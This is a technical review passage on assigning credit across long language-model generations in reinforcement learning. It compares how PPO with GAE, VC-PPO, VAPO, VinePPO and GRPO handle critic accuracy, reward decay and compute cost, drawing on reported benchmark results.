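|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with the actual final score | Any reasonable prefix value | Low noise |
| One-step credit or direct advantage | Expected score under the current policy | Accurate differences and regular updates |
| Keeping the best of several drafts | Any value with the right order, including a hinge-trained one | Scores comparable between drafts |
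| Reweighting tokens | Soft values or log-ratios | The right scale and the same base model |
| Editing hidden states towards a target score | Calibrated expected score | Accurate levels and slopes |

SVPO's beam search, for example, keeps the best drafts. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) edits hidden states to reach a chosen score, so it needs values that do more than rank drafts correctly.

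Useful token credit may still take too much compute to estimate. Singh, Chen and colleagues (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, 2026) estimated values by sampling four continuations at each of five points in a response, then added the differences between these values to GRPO's signal. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this was 1.5 points more accurate than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, and the method was 14.3 points behind at an equal number of tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal training time. The responses were at most 380 tokens long, so there was less noise for token credit to remove than there would be in long solutions.

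Over-optimisation occurs when a policy raises its learned value without becoming better. The clearest sign is a predicted value that keeps rising while accuracy or an independent judge's scores level off or fall. A rapidly growing KL divergence is another sign. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to divergences below 10 because policies beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting. Their steering for helpfulness and harmlessness also made responses longer, and correcting the length reduced the win rate, so part of the gain was associated with the extra length.

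In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues varied the weight on the added credit. Low weights made no clear difference, but a weight of 5 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with ordinary GRPO. In those runs, the entropy of the policy's output rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the policy diverged from the starting model about 30 times as much as it did with low weights. Response length hardly changed, so monitoring length alone would not have revealed the problem.

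A gradient check would also have missed the problem, because the added credit still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the best update while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimisation. But the values came from sampled continuations, not a learned model, so centring and normalising the credit may instead have magnified small, noisy differences. Either way, lowering the credit's weight is the first thing to try. If the values come from a learned model, sampling new continuations from the prefixes it now scores highest will show whether those scores are still accurate.

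## Assigning credit across long generations

In a solution of 10,000 tokens, a typical token has almost no effect on the outcome. This follows from the definition of advantage. Given the prefix before it, each token's advantage averages zero under the policy, so the advantages of different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the final score:

$$\text{Var}(R \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t)^2\big].$$

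In the toy model, the first token contributes 0.0625 to the variance of the score and the second contributes 0.185, for a total of $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$. A score of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the root-mean-square advantage over $T$ tokens is at most $0.5/\sqrt{T}$. This bound is 0.022 for 500 tokens and 0.005 for 10,000.

A few steps may account for most of this variance. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated the chance of success before and after each reasoning step in solutions to MATH problems, and found that most steps hardly changed it. In one example, a single step supplied the key idea, and the model always reached the correct answer after it.

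### Why length makes credit harder

Small advantages are difficult to learn. If a critic's predictions are typically wrong by 0.05 and the true advantages are near 0.005, its token credit will be mostly error and will fluctuate on unimportant words. One remedy is to evaluate units larger than a token, whose effects are easier to measure.

Giving every token the same signal avoids this error, but a wrong answer then lowers the probability of thousands of harmless tokens. These changes average out over many responses, but within any one batch they move the model's shared weights at random, so training becomes slow and erratic. Zhang argues that the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of actions, so 100 times as many actions would make the standard deviation 10 times as large. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the noise, and so does assigning different credit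 to different parts of a response.

The values of early prefixes are hard to estimate because the response can still turn out many ways. If success is 50% likely at the start and 95% likely near the end, estimating the value by sampling takes about five times as many continuations at the start as near the end for the same precision.

Later text can also repair an earlier mistake. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of success before a mistake and a 45% chance after it, because it often corrects the mistake. With a baseline of 0.6, the whole-response signal on the mistake is +0.4 in 45% of cases and −0.6 in the rest. The average of −0.15 is the correct credit, but nearly half of the individual updates encourage the mistake. Comparing the values just before and just after each step removes this noise and also credits the step that makes the repair. If the policy learns to repair the mistake every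 time, the advantage of avoiding it falls to zero, and a score based only on the final answer no longer discourages it.

Value estimates become outdated as the policy improves, and those for early prefixes do so fastest. If the chance of a fatal error falls from 2% to 1% per step, the value of a prefix with 50 steps to go rises from 0.36 to 0.61. With five steps to go, it rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. A critic that isn't updated will increasingly underestimate the chance of success on new responses, especially near the start. Gao and colleagues therefore update their value model on recent responses, whereas DVPO's frozen critic cannot adapt.

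### How PPO loses the final score

PPO usually computes token credit with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up temporal differences with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ per token:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the only reward is the final score $R$ on the last token, and the value after that token is zero. $R$ then appears once in the sum, with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. Each later value $V(s_{t+k})$ appears twice, with weights $\lambda^{k-1}$ and $-\lambda^k$. Collecting these terms gives

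$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The weights on $R$ and the later values sum to 1, so GAE compares the current value with a weighted average of the outcome and the critic's later predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ this average is just the outcome, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is just the next prediction.

| Tokens still to come | Weight on the final score, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Weight on the final score, $\lambda = 0.99$ |
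|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-223}$ | $10^{-44}$ |

With the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 1,000 places from the end receives no usable information from the outcome. This wouldn't matter if the critic were exact, because the later temporal differences would average zero and the expected credit would be right for every $\lambda$. It causes harm when the critic's values are wrong. Suppose the toy responses had 1,000 neutral tokens between the first token and the last, and the critic returned −1 throughout the filler after A and 2 throughout the filler after B. PPO would learn to write B, even though A succeeds more often.

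Training should correct the critic's errors, but the critic often learns from the same kind of average. Its target, $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$, consists almost entirely of its own predictions for the next few dozen tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, information from the final score moves back about 20 tokens each time the critic fully fits its targets. If learning at one prefix did not affect predictions at others, that information would take about 500 such rounds to reach the start of a 10,000-token response.

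### Repairing the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a long chain of thought, the working that precedes an answer. Soon after PPO training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fell. They point out that the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards accumulate along the way and their sums are noisy. Their task has a single score at the end, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

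They trace the collapse to another common practice, starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. The reward model was trained to score finished responses and tends to score earlier prefixes lower. Predicted values therefore rise along a response even when the reasoning makes no progress, and early tokens get advantages that are too high.

The shortening more likely comes from a difference between the signals for stopping and continuing than from a bias that depends only on position. A position-only bias would raise the signal equally for every candidate token, so it would cancel in the expected update. Suppose the expected score is −0.4 for answering immediately and +0.2 for continuing to reason, but the critic wrongly values the current prefix at −0.9. If the model stops, it gets the actual score at once, and the average signal is +0.5. If it continues for 1,000 tokens while the predicted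 value rises by 0.001 per token, GAE gives a signal of about +0.02. The update therefore favours stopping, although continuing is better.

Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

1. **Value pretraining.** Before PPO begins, the policy stays fixed and writes responses. The critic learns their final scores with $\lambda = 1$, so every prefix gets the actual outcome as its target.
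2. **Decoupled GAE.** During PPO, the critic continues to use $\lambda = 1$, while the policy uses a smaller $\lambda$ to limit the noise in its updates.

After value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of PPO, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic had begun to overfit by step 150 of pretraining.

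The main ablation used a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

The ablation in the third row probably doesn't measure the harm from reward decay. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 1 for the critic and varied it for the policy. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The result at 1 matches the ablation on both AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the ablation used $\lambda = 1$ for both models, its 12.5-point loss came from noisier policy updates, not from reward decay.

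They also overstate the theoretical case for decoupling by claiming that any value function can go into the policy's GAE without adding bias. This is true of the subtracted baseline $V(s_t)$ but not of the later values, whose errors bias the update whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. The experiments suggest that some bias is worth accepting for less noise if the critic is reasonably good.

With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO solved 48.8% of AIME 2024 attempts, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. The two methods scored nearly the same on GPQA (48.8% and 49.4%) and on Codeforces programming problems (12.8% and 12.6%). Most of the training data was mathematical, so the benefit may not extend far beyond tasks like those the critic was trained on.

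An overlapping team at ByteDance developed the method further. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, keep both changes and adapt the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length $l$:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

This gives 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. At 0.998, the final score keeps at least half of its weight over about the last 350 tokens, compared with the last 13 at 0.95. But its weight at the first token is still only about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or $2 \times 10^{-9}$, for any long response. The formula extends the range over which the final score has substantial weight in proportion to response length, but most of the response still depends on the critic's learned values.

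VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Removing one component at a time had the following effects.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
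| Without an imitation loss on correct responses | 54 |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The three largest losses come from the components that affect the critic or GAE, as one would expect if the policy depends on learned values. The individual losses can't be treated as separate contributions, because they sum to 123 points while the full method gained 55 over PPO. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smallest differences amount to about two problems. However, three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61.

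Yue and colleagues also compare VAPO with DAPO, a critic-free method that had scored 50 on the same base model, ten points below VAPO. This gap is weaker evidence for a critic than the ablations are, because the DAPO score comes from an earlier report and VAPO also differs from DAPO in ways unrelated to credit, such as the imitation loss. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, lists the accuracy of the value function and the adaptive $\lambda$ among VAPO's open problems.

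### Sampling continuations instead

VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh continuations. At the boundary between two reasoning steps, the current policy completes the response $K$ times, usually nine, and the average score estimates the value of the prefix:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A = \hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}}).$$

Every token in the step receives the same advantage. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, and it can't become outdated because the continuations always come from the current policy.

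Kazemnejad and colleagues used this set-up to measure a learned critic's accuracy. They completed each prefix 256 times and treated the average as the true value. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic was within 0.05 of that value for at most 65% of prefixes, and for fewer early in training. VinePPO's estimates were that close for 70–90% of prefixes. When the policy proposed five possible next steps, the critic's rate of picking the best one was close to the 20% expected by chance for most of training.

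The tolerance of 0.05 is strict for nine samples. If a prefix has a true success rate of 0.5, a nine-sample estimate can pass only if it is 4/9 or 5/9, and it passes about a fifth of the time once the noise in the 256-sample reference is included. VinePPO could therefore reach 70–90% only if most prefixes were almost certain to succeed or fail. This agrees with the finding that most steps change little. It also makes the overall figure less informative about the few uncertain prefixes where credit matters most, and the five-step test is more relevant to training.

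The critic ranked steps poorly even though its explained variance, the usual diagnostic, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. Explained variance is the share of variation in outcomes that the critic's predictions account for. A critic can score well on it by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't compare two steps on the same question.

The critic's errors also grew as the reasoning went on, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, whereas later steps are more varied. VinePPO's sampled continuations give more reliable estimates near the end because fewer outcomes remain possible. Averaging the error over a whole response would hide this difference.

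VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both GSM8K and MATH. Its updates were up to 5 times slower than PPO's with the 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to 2 times slower with the 7-billion-parameter one, but it needed fewer of them. It matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates and 3.0 times less total time with the smaller model, and in 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.51 times less total time with the larger one. It also needed no critic, which saves the 112 GB of memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser take up.

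These results don't isolate the effect of value accuracy, because the two methods also used their values differently. PPO worked best with $\lambda = 1$ in these experiments, so its critic served only as a baseline, while VinePPO used differences between values as one-step credit. The final score doesn't decay at $\lambda = 1$, so decay can't explain PPO's lower accuracy. The responses were at most 1,024 tokens long.

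The method would require much more computation for longer responses. With a boundary every 50 tokens and nine continuations at each, a 500-token response requires roughly 22,500 extra tokens, or 45 times its own length. A 20,000-token response requires about 36 million, or 1,800 times its length, because it has more boundaries and each continuation is longer. Using only ten boundaries would reduce the ratio to 45. Long responses therefore need longer segments or a small selection of important points.

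### One advantage for the whole response

GRPO needs neither a critic nor continuations from intermediate prefixes. For response $i$ in a group of $G$, it subtracts the group's average score and also divides by the spread of the scores:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If one response in 16 is correct, its tokens receive +3.87 and those of the other 15 receive −0.26. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the group provides no training signal. The cost is the extra responses per prompt, though these also serve as training data, unlike VinePPO's continuations.

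Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that $R_i$ is part of its own baseline, which biases the gradient. Without the division by $\sigma$, this bias only multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$, a 6% reduction for 16 responses. The related method RLOO avoids the bias by averaging only the other responses.

The evidence suggests that GRPO is hard to beat by a wide margin. It did far better than ordinary PPO in the long-response experiments, 35.8% against 5.6%, because it doesn't rely on a critic's inaccurate value estimates. VC-PPO led GRPO by 6 points with the shorter context limit and 10 with the longer one, which is consistent with finer credit being more useful for longer responses. But DAPO scored 50 on AIME 2024 without a critic, slightly above VC-PPO's 48.8, so changes unrelated to credit can matter as much. Yue and colleagues also note that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which keeps a critic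 but uses Monte Carlo estimates instead of GAE, performed about as well as critic-free methods.

VinePPO's advantage over GRPO depends on whether its extra sampling is counted. Both methods trained on 64 responses per question, but VinePPO also sampled continuations, and its time savings are relative to PPO. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches using equal compute and found that credit estimated from sampled continuations performed worse than GRPO. GRPO is therefore the sensible starting point for responses of a few hundred tokens. For responses of many thousands of tokens, the evidence better supports a carefully pretrained critic, and sampling continuations is practical only at selected points.

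### Choosing tokens, steps or segments

The credit for a segment is the value after it minus the value before it, which equals the sum of its tokens' advantages. If the values are exact, giving each token this sum instead of its own advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the advantages of later tokens average zero and those of earlier tokens don't depend on which token is chosen. GRPO's signal is the extreme case in which the whole response is one segment.

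Segment length determines which source of noise dominates. In a long segment, each token's signal includes the effects of many other tokens. In a short one, the true difference in value is small relative to the errors in the two estimates. Dividing a response into ten segments allows a root-mean-square advantage of up to 0.16 per segment, compared with 0.005 per token when each of 10,000 tokens is its own segment.

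If a prefix has success rate $q$ and the next segment barely changes it, the difference between two value estimates, each from $K$ sampled continuations, has a variance of $2q(1-q)/K$. A single outcome has a variance of $q(1-q)$. Segment credit is therefore noisier than the whole-response signal with one continuation per boundary, equally noisy with two, and has 2/9 of the variance with nine. VinePPO's accuracy improved as $K$ rose from 1 to 3 to 9.

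Steps are a better unit of credit than tokens when the text has natural boundaries and success depends on complete inferences, as in mathematics. VinePPO splits GSM8K solutions at line breaks. For MATH, it also splits at punctuation, keeps formulas intact, and divides steps longer than 100 characters at places such as equals signs. Zhang describes two other ways to place the boundaries. SPO cuts where the reasoning moves from one subproblem to another, and TEMPO branches at decision points and passes the branches' average scores back up the tree. Token-level credit is worthwhile mainly where a single token can decide the result and the value model can detect the change.

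Larger units also help GAE. If $\lambda = 0.95$ applies once per step instead of once per token, the final score still has a weight of 0.36 at a distance of 20 steps, even if those steps contain thousands of tokens.

### Multi-turn agent tasks

An agent alternates between writing and acting, such as running code or opening a web page, and usually receives one score when the task ends. Zhang gives typical task lengths of 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. In one setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With only one score for the whole task, a wrong command on turn 3 can receive the same penalty as the dozens of sensible actions that follow it.

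A turn is a natural unit for assigning credit. With $\lambda = 0.95$ per turn, the final score still has a weight of about 0.04 over 64 turns, while the same setting per token would leave almost none. Credit within a turn has to be assigned separately, because one turn may contain both a long explanation and the command that matters.

Fresh continuations are harder to obtain for agent tasks than for mathematics. A language model can continue a proof from the prefix alone, but an agent may have deleted a file or changed a database, and copying the conversation doesn't undo that. Comparing two actions fairly requires restoring the environment as well as the text. Zhang also recommends running identical branches several times to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. This precaution applies to plain text too, because feeding a prefix back in doesn't always reproduce the model's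 exact internal state from the original generation.

Without restoration, logs may not show even whether an action helps or hurts. In an example based on Zhang's proof, a hidden setting determines which of two tools an agent uses, each half the time, and the task always succeeds. In one case, tool 2 would have failed whenever the agent used tool 1, so tool 1 is the better choice on average. In the other, tool 1 would have failed whenever the agent used tool 2, so tool 1 is the worse choice. Both cases produce the same log, so more data of this kind can't distinguish them.

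Researchers have proposed many ways to assign credit to turns. ArCHer and AgentPRM learn turn-level critics, HCAPO re-evaluates actions once the outcome is known, and C3 and CCPO estimate what would have happened without a given turn. *Self-Credit* (2026) proposes rescaling credit within a group of runs. In a survey, Zhang counts 31 core methods for agentic or mixed tasks and 21 for reasoning, but doesn't rank them because their experiments differ too much.

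Two findings in the survey support finer credit for agents, though neither isolates the effect of credit assignment. In the first, PPO with one reward per episode failed to learn good multi-turn policies, while ArCHer succeeded. But ArCHer also differs from PPO in other ways; for instance, its critic learns from data that earlier policies produced. In the second, agents trained with episode-level credit tended to fall into repetitive behaviour, known as the echo trap, which Zhang attributes to a noisy gradient. A convincing test would keep the model, tasks, optimiser and number of runs the same and change only how credit is assigned.

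Some tests in mathematics come closer to this standard. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 16.3% with IPVRM's prefix signal and 14.0% with DPO log-ratios, so the source of credit affected accuracy under the same algorithm. A value model that scores prefixes well and takes little compute may therefore be worth trying where the repeated sampling that Singh and colleagues tested takes too much.

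### Preference labels and checkable answers

Nearly all of this evidence on long responses comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. VC-PPO, VAPO, VinePPO and IPVRM all learn from whether answers are correct, not from preferences between responses. Chen and colleagues start from preferences, using a reward model and Anthropic's dialogue data. Their full method, which divides the score among sentences and then tokens, won 54.5% of comparisons with its sentence-only version and lost 35.4%. Against the token-only version, it won 48.6% and lost 41.6%. These results support combining sentence-level and token-level credit for ordinary dialogue, but not for reasoning over tens of thousands of tokens.

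Some of the findings should also apply to training on preferences. The decay in GAE is arithmetic, so it occurs wherever the final score comes from. A critic that starts as a copy of a preference-trained reward model also has the problem that value pretraining is meant to fix.

Continuations are less dependable with a reward model. Averaging more of them brings the estimate closer to the true success rate when a program checks the answers, but with a reward model the average converges to the model's expected score, including any bias towards length or style. GRPO's division by $\sigma$ can also magnify small score differences. If two responses score 0.50 and 0.51, their normalised advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1, so a difference too small to reflect any real preference affects every token in both responses as much as a large one would.
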